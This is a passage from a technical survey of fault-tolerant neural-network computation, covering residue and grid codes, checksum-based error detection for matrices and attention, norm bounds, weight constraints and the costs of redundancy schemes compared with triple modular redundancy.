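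The amount of hardware grows in proportion to the number of moduli. Adding 55 and 53 to the four 6-bit moduli would let the decoder correct any single wrong remainder in an 18-bit sum with 50% more analogue hardware, compared with 200% more for TMR. (The two added moduli are smaller than the other four, but the range has enough room to spare.) However, the decoder would have to compare 15 groups of four remainders for every sum. Demirkiran and colleagues warn that this can take too much computation with many moduli, and they recommend more efficient decoding algorithms. Their earlier paper overstates the number of detectable errors by one, which the later paper corrects.

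Other hardware designs have used residues mainly for precision or efficiency. *Mirage* (2023), a light-based accelerator for training, holds sums in optical phase. *ResISC* (Tabrizchi, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2025) encodes images as residues inside the camera sensor and adds a special unit for activation functions. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues) reviews residue systems and error-correcting codes as separate remedies for imprecise analogue memory.

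Digital chips have less to gain from residue codes because they don't need converters between analog and digital signals. Sakellariou, Paliouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration*, completed the layout of a digital residue accelerator for a 22-nanometre process. It handles 3-bit to 8-bit numbers and is up to 1.2 times as energy-efficient as the same design with ordinary integers.

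### Correcting errors with faulty parts

The error calculations for the analogue accelerators assume that the digital decoder never fails. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, call this error correction, because perfect parts repair damaged data. They reserve the term "fault-tolerant computation" for a system in which every part can fail, including those that make the repairs. Such a system must still carry out a calculation of any length with as small a chance of error as the designer wants.

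A single majority vote is no more reliable than its voter. If three logic gates each fail 1% of the time, a perfect voter gives the wrong result only 0.03% of the time, but a voter that also fails 1% of the time makes the result no better than one gate's. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a solution that keeps every bit as three copies and uses three voters, each of which produces one copy for the next step. One failed voter then spoils only one copy, which the next round of voting can repair. To reduce the error further, the designer replaces every gate, including those in the voters, with a version protected in the same way, and repeats this as often as necessary.

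This helps only if the basic gates' failure rate, p, is low enough. A protected gate fails only if at least two of its parts fail, so when p is small, its failure rate is roughly Cp², where C depends on the number of harmful pairs. If C = 20, successive rounds of protection reduce a 1% failure rate to 0.2%, then 0.008%, then about one in eight million, but they raise a 6% rate to 7.2%, then 10.4%. The fault-tolerance threshold, below which protection reduces the failure rate, is 1/C, or 5% in this example. For circuits made only of two-input NAND gates, Zlokapa and colleagues cite a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

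They adapt the design to ReLU neurons that sometimes output zero instead of the correct value. Neurons produce numbers, not yes-or-no answers, so a median takes the place of the majority vote. Four ReLU neurons can calculate the median m of three non-negative numbers a, b and c:

x = ReLU(a − b)

y = ReLU(−a + c + x)

z = ReLU(b − c + x)

m = ReLU(a + b − c + y − z)

If all three copies should be 6 but b has failed and is 0, then x = 6, y = 6 and z = 0, so m = 6 + 0 − 6 + 6 − 0 = 6, which is correct. If neuron y also fails, m is 0. When all three copies are working, x, y and z are all 0, so only a failure of the last neuron matters. A single failure therefore does limited damage, and the threshold is above zero, at about 3.72% in simulations.

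Von Neumann's layout needs a very large number of neurons to protect one. Each level of protection has nine copies of the original gate and three voters. If each voter is a median built from four neurons, one neuron becomes 21 after one level and 441 after two.

### Gaussian noise and grid codes

Repeating a value works much better for bits than for continuous numbers. If seven copies of a bit are each wrong 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about three times in ten million. If each copy of a continuous value has Gaussian noise, averaging N copies divides the noise only by √N, so seven copies reduce it by a factor of 2.6, and reducing it a thousandfold takes a million copies.

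Zlokapa and colleagues found a more efficient code in the brain. Grid cells are nerve cells that help mammals keep track of their location. Each group fires at regularly spaced places, and the spacing, or period, differs between groups. Together, the groups record a position as a set of phases, each showing how far the animal is through one period. For a number x and a period λ, the phase is the fractional part of x/λ.

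If the periods are whole numbers, the phases are simply remainders divided by their moduli. With the periods 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the number 23 has the phases 2/3, 3/5, 2/7, 1/11 and 10/13. To decode them, the network gives each permitted number x a score,

cos 2π(x/λ₁ − φ₁) + … + cos 2π(x/λ_M − φ_M),

where φ₁ to φ_M are the stored phases, and chooses the number with the highest score. Without noise, 23 scores 5, while 24 scores about 2.2 and 44 about 2.4. If every phase is wrong by a twentieth of a cycle, 23 still scores about 4.8. A residue code can repair a few remainders however wrong they are, but it can't cope if all of them are slightly wrong. Grid codes suit analogue noise because they can.

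In the full design, the permitted numbers are far apart compared with the periods, so the phases of different numbers are practically unrelated and a wrong number's score averages zero. The correct number's average score grows in proportion to M, the number of periods, while the random variation grows only as √M. The probability of choosing a wrong number therefore falls exponentially as M increases. Decoding also removes the noise completely because it returns one of the permitted numbers, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

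The network can calculate with encoded numbers because phases add like remainders. To compute AND, it represents "false" as 0 and "true" as a fixed number a, and adds the phases of the two inputs. The sum decodes to 0, a or 2a. The weights that encode the result produce the phases of a if the sum is 2a and those of 0 otherwise. As with residues, the activation function acts between decoding and encoding, but here noisy neurons carry out both steps. Grid codes don't reliably correct errors from connections that fail completely, so the design adds a repetition code for those.

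### What the threshold theorem covers

The main theorem concerns Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no values with gates such as AND and NOT. If the noise in each neuron and the failure rate of each connection are below certain thresholds, a network of faulty neurons can evaluate a formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε. The number of neurons it needs grows no faster than

N log(N/ε).

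The logarithm appears because keeping the total failure probability of N gates within ε requires each gate to fail with a probability of only about ε/N. It grows slowly, so for ε = 0.001, going from a million gates to a billion increases the protection needed for each gate by only a third. In this theorem, neurons can have only a fixed number of connections, and the thresholds don't depend on the size of the formula.

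The expression omits a constant factor that can be very large. Zlokapa and colleagues estimated the thresholds for one version with 10 periods and 3,000 copies of each phase, which uses 30,000 neurons to hold one encoded value. This version tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 70%, both above their estimates for real nerve cells (0.5 and 50%).

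The theorem also applies only to Boolean formulas, in which each gate's result goes to only one other gate. In a trained network, a neuron's output usually goes to every neuron in the next layer. The two-bit multiplier that the team simulated handles this by making corrected copies of encoded values, but the theorem does not cover such circuits. A trained network would need a very large number of gates, since an 8-bit multiplication takes hundreds and a neuron may perform thousands of multiplications.

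The team also analysed a design closer to an ordinary neural network, with normally distributed whole-number weights. The number of periods it needs is about

e^(aσ²) · (1 + 2σ²) · log(1/ε), with a = 4π²(1 + Smα²/3),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, S the number of permitted values, m the number of inputs and α the standard deviation of the weights. For a neuron with 512 inputs, 256 permitted values and α = 1, a is about 1.7 million. The factor e^(aσ²) is then about 6 for σ = 0.001 but almost 1,000 for σ = 0.002. Wide layers thus need either very quiet neurons or an enormous number of periods. The theorem shows that reliable computation with noisy neurons is possible, but it doesn't provide a cheap way to protect an existing network.

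### Replicated threshold units

Gaussian noise is much easier to control if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, studied networks of such units, called McCulloch-Pitts neurons. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, the bias is a whole number, and a unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus the bias is at least 0.

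The sums are always whole numbers, so hardware can place the dividing line at −1/2, and any disturbance smaller than 1/2 is harmless. Norton increases this margin to r/2 by making r copies of every unit, where r is odd, and connecting each copy to all the copies of its inputs. The bias changes from θ to rθ + (r − 1)/2. The network then needs r times as many units and r² times as many connections. As in Phatak and Koren's scheme, no separate voter is needed, but here each unit turns its sum back into exactly 0 or 1.

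An AND unit, for example, calculates x + y − 2 and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0. With three copies of each input, it adds the six values and subtracts 5. If both inputs are on, the result is 1, and one wrong copy lowers it only to 0, so the unit still outputs 1. If only one input is on, the result is −2, and one wrong copy can raise it only to −1, so the unit still outputs 0. Two wrong copies can change the output.

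Norton proved, with the proof checker Rocq, that enough copies can overcome Gaussian noise of any size in the weighted sums. The number needed grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the calculation's length, apart from small corrections. In one test, a network with 41,967 units had to print a complete description of itself in about 1.7 million steps. The original network failed after 143 bytes with noise of standard deviation 0.10, but a version with three copies of each unit finished even at 0.25. Extra copies help less if the noise arises separately in every connection, because r copies then reduce its effect by a factor of only √r.

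The method is much weaker if a unit's output itself flips at random. For example, with r copies of everything, an OR unit whose k inputs are all 0 reads kr values and wrongly outputs 1 if at least (r + 1)/2 of them have flipped. If each value flips with probability ε, the expected number of flips is krε, which exceeds r/2 when ε is greater than 1/(2k). Adding copies then makes a wrong output more likely. Norton proved that replication works if ε is below 1/(2ek), where e is about 2.718 and k is the largest number of inputs to any unit.

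The largest units in the test network have 256 inputs, so replication is guaranteed to work for flip rates below about 0.07%. Dividing these units into trees with at most eight inputs per unit would raise the limit to 2.3%, but each step would then pass through 17 layers instead of 13. Neurons in language models often have thousands of inputs, and for 4,096 inputs the guaranteed limit would be only 0.0045%. The proof also doesn't extend to ReLU neurons, because they pass on a range of values instead of restoring a disturbed sum to 0 or 1.

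### Residue checks and models trained to tolerate gaps

A trained network can also learn to tolerate errors that the hardware detects but doesn't correct. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) simulates a chip that saves energy by running at a voltage too low for reliable arithmetic. The chip carries an extra remainder through every weighted sum and checks it after every four products. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous subtotal. In a 12-bit example, a 3-bit remainder adds only a few per cent to the arithmetic circuitry, whereas full correction could easily need more circuitry than it protects.

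To the language model, a failed check looks as if four weights had briefly become zero. McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of Llama-type models, with 8 million to 930 million parameters, while dropping random groups of four at rates of up to 20%. They measured each model's useful capacity as η/N, where N is its size and η is the size of an ordinary model that performs equally well on perfect hardware. As models grew, this fraction first fell and then rose again. The data fit the curve

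ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

where n is the logarithm of model size relative to a reference size and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. If the models had simply learned to repeat information, the fraction should have kept falling. McCourt and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the models learn more efficient codes, and they conjecture that the useful fraction stays above zero at any size if faults are rare enough.

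By contrast, models trained without faults lost performance quickly when faults appeared, and at high enough fault rates, more training data made them worse. This fits the earlier fault-injection studies, where size alone gave no protection. Size seems to help only if the model trains with faults, and such training takes more data.

The curve can't keep rising indefinitely, because a faulty model would eventually have more useful capacity than its size allows. McCourt and colleagues include another term for very large models, but its effect was too small to measure in their experiments. The six largest designs also had at most 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with up to 320 for the smaller ones, so the evidence is weakest at the sizes where the recovery matters most. Testing the conjecture on models with about 100 billion parameters would take an estimated 10²⁶ operations.

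The simulations also assume that the check catches every error and that the activation functions, normalisation and embeddings run on reliable hardware. A 3-bit remainder modulo 7 would catch any single flipped bit in a sum, because no power of two is a multiple of 7. But if a fault produced a random wrong value, the error would be a multiple of 7 about one time in seven, and the wrong value would reach the model undetected.

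## Check neurons and linear constraints on weights

McCourt and colleagues' simulated chip checks every weighted sum separately, but one extra neuron can check a whole layer. The extra neuron's weights are the sums of the other neurons' weights, so its output before the activation function must equal the sum of theirs. If it doesn't, there is an error somewhere in the layer.

### One sum to detect an error, a second to locate it

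The table shows a layer of three neurons with inputs 2 and 1. The plain check neuron's weights and bias are the sums of the three neurons' weights and biases. For the weighted check neuron, the values for neuron 2 are doubled and those for neuron 3 are tripled before summing.

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Output before activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | −2, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 0 | 6 |
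| plain check | 2, 6 | 1 | 11 |
| weighted check | 2, 15 | 2 | 21 |

Without faults, both checks agree with the outputs: 7 − 2 + 6 = 11, and 7 + 2 × (−2) + 3 × 6 = 21. Suppose a faulty multiplier makes neuron 3 output 11 instead of 6. The plain sum rises to 16, which is 5 too high, and the weighted sum rises to 36, which is 15 too high. Since 15/5 = 3, the error is in neuron 3, and subtracting 5 from its output restores the correct value.

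If only neuron j is wrong, by δ, the two differences are δ and jδ. Their ratio, j, identifies the faulty neuron, and the first difference gives the size of the error. The repair works whether the neuron's output is too high or too low, unlike the AND correction for split neurons, and it doesn't require repeating the calculation.

Two errors can cause a wrong correction. If neurons 1 and 3 are both 5 too high, the differences are 10 and 20. Their ratio is 2, so the correction subtracts 10 from neuron 2, which was right. If one neuron is 5 too high and another 5 too low, the plain check passes, but the weighted check still fails. An error in a check neuron is easy to recognise because only one of the two comparisons fails.

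The check also detects a weight that changes in memory after the designer has calculated the check weights, as long as the input to that weight isn't zero. It can't detect a wrong input from an earlier layer, because the sums agree for any input.

Two check neurons add only 0.4% to a layer of 512 neurons, whereas splitting every neuron doubles the layer. But the check weights may not fit in int8, because the sum of 256 int8 weights can be anywhere from −32,768 to 32,512. A designer can write each sum as 256h + l, where h and l both fit in int8, and use one check neuron for the h values and another for the l values. The comparison then has to use the full-width sums, before the hardware rescales them to eight bits.

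### Why the check comes before the activation function

In the example, ReLU changes the outputs 7, −2 and 6 to 7, 0 and 6, which add up to 13. The plain check neuron still outputs 11, so a check after ReLU would report a fault even in a network that has none. This happens because the check relies on linearity, and an activation function isn't linear. Full copies of a neuron can still be compared after the activation function.

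Redinbo (2023), in *Safe Use of Neural Networks*, therefore checks a layer's weighted sums and activation functions separately. For the weighted sums, the system calculates one set of check values from the layer's outputs and another directly from its inputs, using a table that combines the weights with an error-detecting code. If the two sets disagree, the system repeats the step. For the activation functions, Redinbo bases the check values on a Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates the function. Another option is to calculate each activation twice, which adds little work because a layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,144 multiplications but only 512 activations.

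### Checksums for matrices and convolutions

A check neuron is a simple case of algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984. When a computer processes a batch of inputs as one matrix product, the check neuron is an extra column in the weight matrix. The batch can also include a check input, which is the sum of all the other inputs. A single wrong value in the product then causes a mismatch in one row sum and one column sum, and the error is where that row and column cross.

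*FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) extended this to convolutional networks. Convolution distributes over addition, so convolving the sum of all the images with the sum of all the filters must give the sum of all the outputs. For 64 images and 128 filters, one extra convolution checks 8,192 others. The software also has to allow for the biases, each of which appears 64 times in the output sum.

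This check needs little computation and runs every time. If it fails, the software tries to correct the error with weighted checksums, starting with the one that needs the least computation and moving on to more demanding sums over rows and columns if necessary. Zhao and colleagues assume at most one fault per convolution, but note that one fault can corrupt a whole row or column of results. When they injected such errors, the first correction repaired fewer than 5% of them.

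On processor-based servers, the protection added about 4% to 8% to the running time of four image networks. Older matrix checksums added 28% to 61% on the same networks, partly because the matrices in convolutions have awkward shapes. The row correction takes about as much computation as processing two images, so it adds relatively little only for large batches. For a single image, repeating the convolution would take less computation.

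### Checking attention with one extra value

Attention can be checked through its last step, which is a weighted average, even though it contains a softmax, the non-linear function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. Flash-ABFT, the method in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025), adds to each value vector one element equal to the sum of the others.

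Suppose that attention gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to the value vectors (1, 4) and (3, 6). The output is (2.5, 5.5), which sums to 8. The extra elements are the sums of the value vectors, 5 and 9, and their weighted average is also 8. The hardware calculates this average alongside the ordinary output, so checking the output takes a single comparison.

Titopoulos and colleagues report that Flash-ABFT adds 5.3% to the area of an attention accelerator and less than 1.9% to its energy use. These figures come from chip-design software, and the energy figure leaves out memory. In 10,000 fault injections for each of four language models, the check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of single bit flips. Most of the others hit the checking circuit and caused false alarms, and 0.3% to 0.5% went unnoticed.

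The detection rates are surprisingly high given how the check works. Both sides of the comparison use the same softmax weights, so a wrong query or score changes both sides consistently and the sums still agree. But the injected faults included errors in the registers that hold the queries, which take up much of the accelerator's storage. The published description doesn't explain how the check could detect those errors, so it is safest to treat Flash-ABFT as a check on the averaging step, and the scores need a separate check.

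### Rounding and the tolerance it requires

With whole numbers, the two sides of a check agree exactly, so any difference indicates an error. With floating-point numbers, they can differ even when a network has no faults, because the computer rounds the values. The bfloat16 format can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128, and only even numbers between 256 and 512. If three neurons should each output 100.3, the computer rounds each output to 100.5, and they add up to 301.5. The check neuron should output 300.9, which the computer rounds to 300. The check therefore has to tolerate a difference of 1.5, and an error of 1 in one neuron could go undetected.

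The difficulty is choosing the tolerance. The classical formula is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of the format. For 4,096 products, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula doesn't apply to bfloat16 sums of this length.

Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, estimate the tolerance from the data instead. They need the spread of the values in each row, which is slow to calculate, so they use an upper limit on the variance:

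variance ≤ (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum).

In bfloat16, their tolerance is 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference. An earlier method, A-ABFT, gives 300 to 4,233 times. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each type of test data. The share of flips it detected in a medium-sized matrix product depended mainly on the exponent bit:

| Exponent bit, counted from zero | Change in the value | Flips detected |
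|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 0–20% |
| 1 | 4 times | 36–70% |
| 2 | 16 times | 73–100% |
| 3 | 256 times | over 99.8% |
| 4 to 7 | at least 65,536 times | 100% |

Errors are harder to detect in larger matrices. With 4,096 rows and columns, V-ABFT detected between 0% and 68% of flips in bit 2, depending on the data. GPUs usually add up bfloat16 products in 32 bits and round only the final result, so a check before that rounding can use a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller. Adding this check requires changes to the matrix-multiplication software. On Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, fault-tolerant multiplication with V-ABFT took 11.98% longer on average.

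Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences directly. Khosla used 20,000 fault-free multiplications on an Nvidia T4 GPU to extrapolate the tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. With this tolerance, the check detected 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It detected 156 of 200 sign flips and none of the 600 errors in the lowest three bits. An exponent flip can escape detection when it changes a 1 to a 0, because this shrinks the value and the error can't be larger than the value itself.

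The real false-alarm rate is probably higher than one in a million. In a pilot run of 2,000 fault-free multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the tolerance of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. If the rate were one in a million, a run of that size would have only about a 0.2% chance of producing a false alarm. Khosla also warns that the tolerance applies to only one GPU model and matrix size.

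The most discouraging evidence comes from real faulty hardware. Khosla cites *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), in which a checksum test in 32-bit arithmetic detected no errors on 14 of 15 faulty machines because the errors were too small compared with the matrices. In bfloat16, the same test raised false alarms on healthy machines.

The software also has to treat NaN as an error explicitly. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a test that only checks whether the difference exceeds the tolerance misses the most obvious failures. Khosla found this mistake in the study's own analysis before publication, and Titopoulos and colleagues list NaN as a cause of undetected faults in attention.

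### Norm bounds and selective checks

A tolerance already lets small errors through, so a cruder test may do almost as well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of a weighted sum is at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector. For neuron 3 in the example, these lengths are √17 and √5, so its output must lie between −9.22 and 9.22. The faulty output of 11 is outside this range, but an output of 9 would pass.

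*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) uses one such limit for all the outputs of a layer. When bits were flipped in the outputs of four language models with seven to eight billion parameters, the limit detected 99% as many faults as V-ABFT. Neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs. Checksums added about 6% to 13% to the running time, while the limit added less than 5%, and almost nothing for the larger models.

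The limit was much less effective in a mixture-of-experts model, where it detected only 55% as many faults as checksums did. In such a model, a small layer called the router sends each word to a few of several sub-networks, so a small error in the router can change which sub-networks process a word. The router in this model has only eight outputs, which probably gives V-ABFT a tighter tolerance. Routers account for very little of a model's arithmetic, so designers could use checksums in the router and norm bounds elsewhere.

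A norm bound can't detect a value that is too small, so it always misses a false zero, the most common wrong value in the gate-level GPU simulation. Altenbernd and colleagues injected only bit flips, so the 99% figure may not hold for faults in computing circuits. A checksum detects a false zero if the missing value is larger than the tolerance.

Checking fewer layers can also save time. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that errors do less harm in layers that widen the data than in layers that narrow it. They put checksums only on layers that keep or reduce the width, such as the projection that follows the wide hidden layer of a transformer block. This protected 31% to 32% of the matrix work in three language models and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. They estimated the saving by counting operations, so the actual time saved may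 differ.

Selective checks may work even better for permanent defects. A faulty circuit usually produces errors in many layers, so checking a few layers could reveal it, though only after some wrong results have got through. In language models, those results can last because attention stores keys and values for later words. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that later checks don't catch a wrong value in this store, because the new calculations are correct for the wrong input.

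### Constraints built into the weights

A designer can constrain the weights of existing neurons to allow error checking without adding check neurons. If the last neuron's weights are the negative of the sum of the other neurons' weights, the layer's outputs before the activation function always add up to zero. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds an error-correcting code for real numbers from constraints like this one.

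They use two kinds of constraint. One kind links whole neurons. For a list of coefficients a₁, …, aₚ, the weighted total of the neurons' weights on every input must be zero, which makes

a₁y₁ + … + aₚyₚ = 0

for the layer's outputs y₁ to yₚ, whatever the input. The zero-sum rule is the case in which every coefficient is 1. Constraints of the other kind apply to the individual weights in the layer. Each gives every weight its own coefficient, often a random one, and requires the total to be zero. These say nothing about the outputs, but they help to locate damaged weights.

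While the network runs, the software tests only whether the outputs satisfy the first kind of constraint. If they don't, it looks for the changes to the stored weights that would satisfy all the constraints again with the smallest sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). Minimising this sum favours a few large changes over many small ones. Standard linear-programming software can solve this problem.

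Suppose three weights a, b and c have to satisfy a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, as −4, −4 and 4 do. A fault changes c to 9, so both sums become 5. Subtracting 5 from c fixes both sums with a total change of 5. Subtracting 5 from both a and b would also fix them, but with a total change of 10. The software makes the smaller change, which correctly restores c to 4. Real layers have far fewer constraints than weights, so this method works only if a small share of the weights are wrong.

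Lu and colleagues tested the code on one layer in each of two networks by adding large random errors to the weights. On MNIST handwritten digits, they protected the first layer, which has 200,704 weights, and accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 210 wrong weights. That count is uncertain because the paper describes 56 groups of columns, but its stated number of errors per group gives a total of 210 only if there are 14 groups. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they protected the output layer of a network that had 93.18% accuracy without the code. Accuracy was stable with up to 210 wrong weights out of 5,120, or about 4%.

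These experiments provide little evidence about computation errors. The errors added to the outputs were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correction formula also simplifies to multiplying the inputs by the repaired weights, so it amounts to repeating the calculation, which doesn't help against permanent faults.

### What the constraints change

A trained network doesn't normally satisfy such constraints, so Lu and colleagues project its weights onto them, making the smallest change that satisfies them all. Ignoring biases, the three neurons in the earlier example have the weights (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, 4). To make each column add up to zero, the projection subtracts 2/3 from every first weight and 2 from every second weight. For the inputs 2 and 1, all three outputs then fall by 10/3, from 7, −3 and 6 to about 3.67, −6.33 and 2.67. The projection therefore slightly changes the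 function the network computes, whereas an exact split leaves that function unchanged.

In an output layer, the projection for the zero-sum rule lowers every class score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. This explains why the rule didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a result Lu and colleagues call surprising. The 500 random constraints don't guarantee the same ranking. If the weights are unrelated to the constraints, projecting 5,120 weights to satisfy all 500 constraints removes about 10% of the weights' total squared size. The test networks tolerated that, but a network with less spare capacity might not.

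Rounding also complicates the zero test. The published algorithm checks for exactly zero, so a floating-point version would need a tolerance. In int8, a designer could keep the zero-sum rule exact by rounding a few weights the other way until each column adds up to zero, much as the quantization-aware split makes two halves add up. This adjustment wouldn't work for constraints with random coefficients.

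### Projection Healing

In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) impose approximate linear constraints during training. Their method, Projection Healing, trains an int8 network so that each neuron's weights, read in order, form a fairly smooth curve. It aims for a combination of at most 32 slow cosine waves to account for 95% of the weights' squared size. A flipped high bit then stands out as a spike. Training applies the same kind of constraint to the neurons' sums before activation.

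At its simplest, with only one wave, the curve is a flat line. Suppose that a neuron has four weights of 10 and that a flip of the sign bit turns the last into −118. The method repairs it as follows:

1. It fits the curve to the damaged weights. Here this is their mean, −22.
2. It scores each weight by its squared distance from the curve, divided by the square of the largest weight. The damaged weight scores 0.66 and the others 0.07.
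3. If the largest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the average, it sets the weights that score above about 0.35 to zero and fits the curve again. The new mean is 7.5.
4. It replaces the damaged weight with the value on the new curve, 7.5.

The second fit is necessary because the spike pulls the first fit far from the correct value. The repair still falls short of 10 because the second mean includes the zero. For a perfectly smooth curve, a repaired weight recovers on average 1 − k/N of its value, where k is the number of waves and N is the number of weights. With 32 waves, that is 84% for a neuron with 200 weights and 67% for one with 96.

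Ma and Bloom simulated radiation damage in six small networks that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. They measured how much damage could build up before the operator had to reload a clean copy of the weights, which engineers call scrubbing. If the operator accepted 5% more prediction error, Projection Healing extended the scrub interval by a median factor of 2.04 compared with an unprotected network, and standard single-error ECC extended it by a factor of 1.62. If the operator accepted 50% more error, the factors were 1.96 and 1.07.

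The advantage depends on radiation strikes that flip several neighbouring bits at once, which made up a third of the strikes in the main tests. When they made up only a tenth, ECC allowed a longer interval at the 5% level. Some of the gain also comes from training with simulated faults. Ma and Bloom found that the full method reduced the excess error from faults by 13.7% on average compared with training that had no smoothness penalty or repairs, and that it made no difference on one of the six tasks.

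The detector mainly catches sign-bit flips. Allowing for false alarms, it flags about 77% of them but only 4% of flips in the next bit. It also flags 9% of healthy rows, but repairing them raises the prediction error by only about 0.5%. By contrast, the range check on equally split int8 values detects any single flip in the top two bits.

Without faults, the smoothness penalty raised prediction error by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% for the network that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a reactor tube. That network therefore exceeds a 5% limit, measured from the unprotected network's error, before any fault occurs. With repairs, a typical layer takes about 2 to 2.5 times the original arithmetic in total if the software repairs the stored weights only once every 256 runs. Repairing them on every run would take about 130 times the arithmetic when the network processes one input at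 a time.

Those savings depend on a schedule that Ma and Bloom didn't test, since their simulations never wrote repaired weights back to memory. They injected faults only into stored weights and biases, and assumed that the scales, the temporary floating-point copy of the weights, and the activations had no errors except those caused by damaged weights. They also didn't compare the method with error-correcting codes that use spare bits inside the weights. All six networks are fully connected, with at most about 70,000 parameters, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks or transformers. An existing network must be retrained to use the method, because the repairs fail unless its weights follow the smooth curves.

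## Cost and coverage compared with other protection schemes

Projection Healing adds a lot of arithmetic but no neurons, while splitting adds neurons and needs very little checking. How such methods compare depends on whether we measure neurons, stored weights, multiplications, chip area or time.

Splitting a fraction p of a network's N neurons increases the total to (1 + p)N, while triplicating the same neurons increases it to (1 + 2p)N. Neither figure includes the correction unit or the voter. By this count, splitting always has half the overhead of TMR, which is the basis for the saving reported in the 2023 comparison.

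### Why neuron counts mislead

Each copy needs its own incoming weights, and splitting also adds outgoing weights. Splitting a fraction p of the neurons in two neighbouring layers multiplies the number of weights between them by (1 + p)², or 1 + 2p + p². Triplicating the same fraction multiplies it by only 1 + 2p.

Consider a fully connected network with 256 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. It has 134,154 weights and biases. The table shows how much each method adds:

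| Method | Hidden neurons, a quarter protected | Stored numbers, a quarter protected | Stored numbers, all protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | +25% | +40.3% | +197.7% |
| TMR | +50% | +49.0% | +196.2% |
| Splitting, with each pair merged into one output | +25% | +24.5% | +98.1% |

With a quarter of the hidden neurons protected, splitting adds half as many neurons as triple modular redundancy (TMR) but more than four-fifths as much storage. With all of them protected, it needs slightly more storage than TMR. In a deep network, most weights connect two hidden layers, so splitting tends to need more storage than TMR whatever fraction is protected. Splitting adds half as much storage as TMR only if the correction unit merges the outputs of each pair of split neurons. The number of multiplications follows almost the same pattern, because a fully connected network uses each weight once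 per input.

In a convolutional network, the amount of computation a copy adds also depends on the layer. One output value requires C × K × K multiplications, where C is the number of input channels and K is the width of the filter. With a 3 × 3 filter, that is 27 multiplications for a colour image with three channels, but 18,576 for a deep layer with 2,064 input channels.

### Triplicating only the critical neurons

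This difference explains some surprisingly low overheads in Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues' *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They ranked neurons mainly by the average size of their outputs, counting every position in an output map as a neuron. They then triplicated the top 1%, 2.5% or 5% and removed the same share from the bottom of the ranking to offset the extra computation. If no two copies agree, the voter outputs zero.

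The networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs using 32-bit floating-point numbers. With 5% of neurons triplicated and 5% removed, the changes were:

| Network | Memory | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | +22.56% | +0.12% |
| ResNet-32 | +15.45% | −0.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.04% | −0.87% |
| DenseNet-161 | +0.01% | −0.76% |

In DenseNet-161, most of the added multiplications were in the first layer, where each neuron has only three input channels. The removed neurons were mostly in deeper layers, where each one needs far more computation. The figures are negative because pruning removed more computation than triplication added, so the same network would need even less computation with pruning alone.

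Ruospo and colleagues tested the protection by setting neurons to zero in order of importance. DenseNet-161 kept more than 80% accuracy when the top 8% of its neurons were affected and the top 5% were protected. The test is harsh on the unprotected neurons because it targets the most important ones first, but it is lenient on the voter because the method assumes that at most one copy of each protected neuron fails.

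*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single voter can become a point of failure for the whole system. It also describes an alternative with lower overhead for registers, the small memories inside a processor. This scheme keeps two copies of the register, each with a parity bit that records whether its number of 1s is odd or even. When the copies differ, the circuit finds the one that no longer matches its parity bit and overwrites it with the other. On programmable chips, the scheme's logic overhead was half that of full triple modular redundancy (TMR), and its register overhead was about a sixth lower.

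Parity bits would help a split neuron in the same way, by showing which half had changed after the calculation. The correction unit could then repair flips from 1 to 0, which the AND makes worse. Parity wouldn't reveal an arithmetic error that occurred before the circuit calculated it.

### Copies with fewer bits

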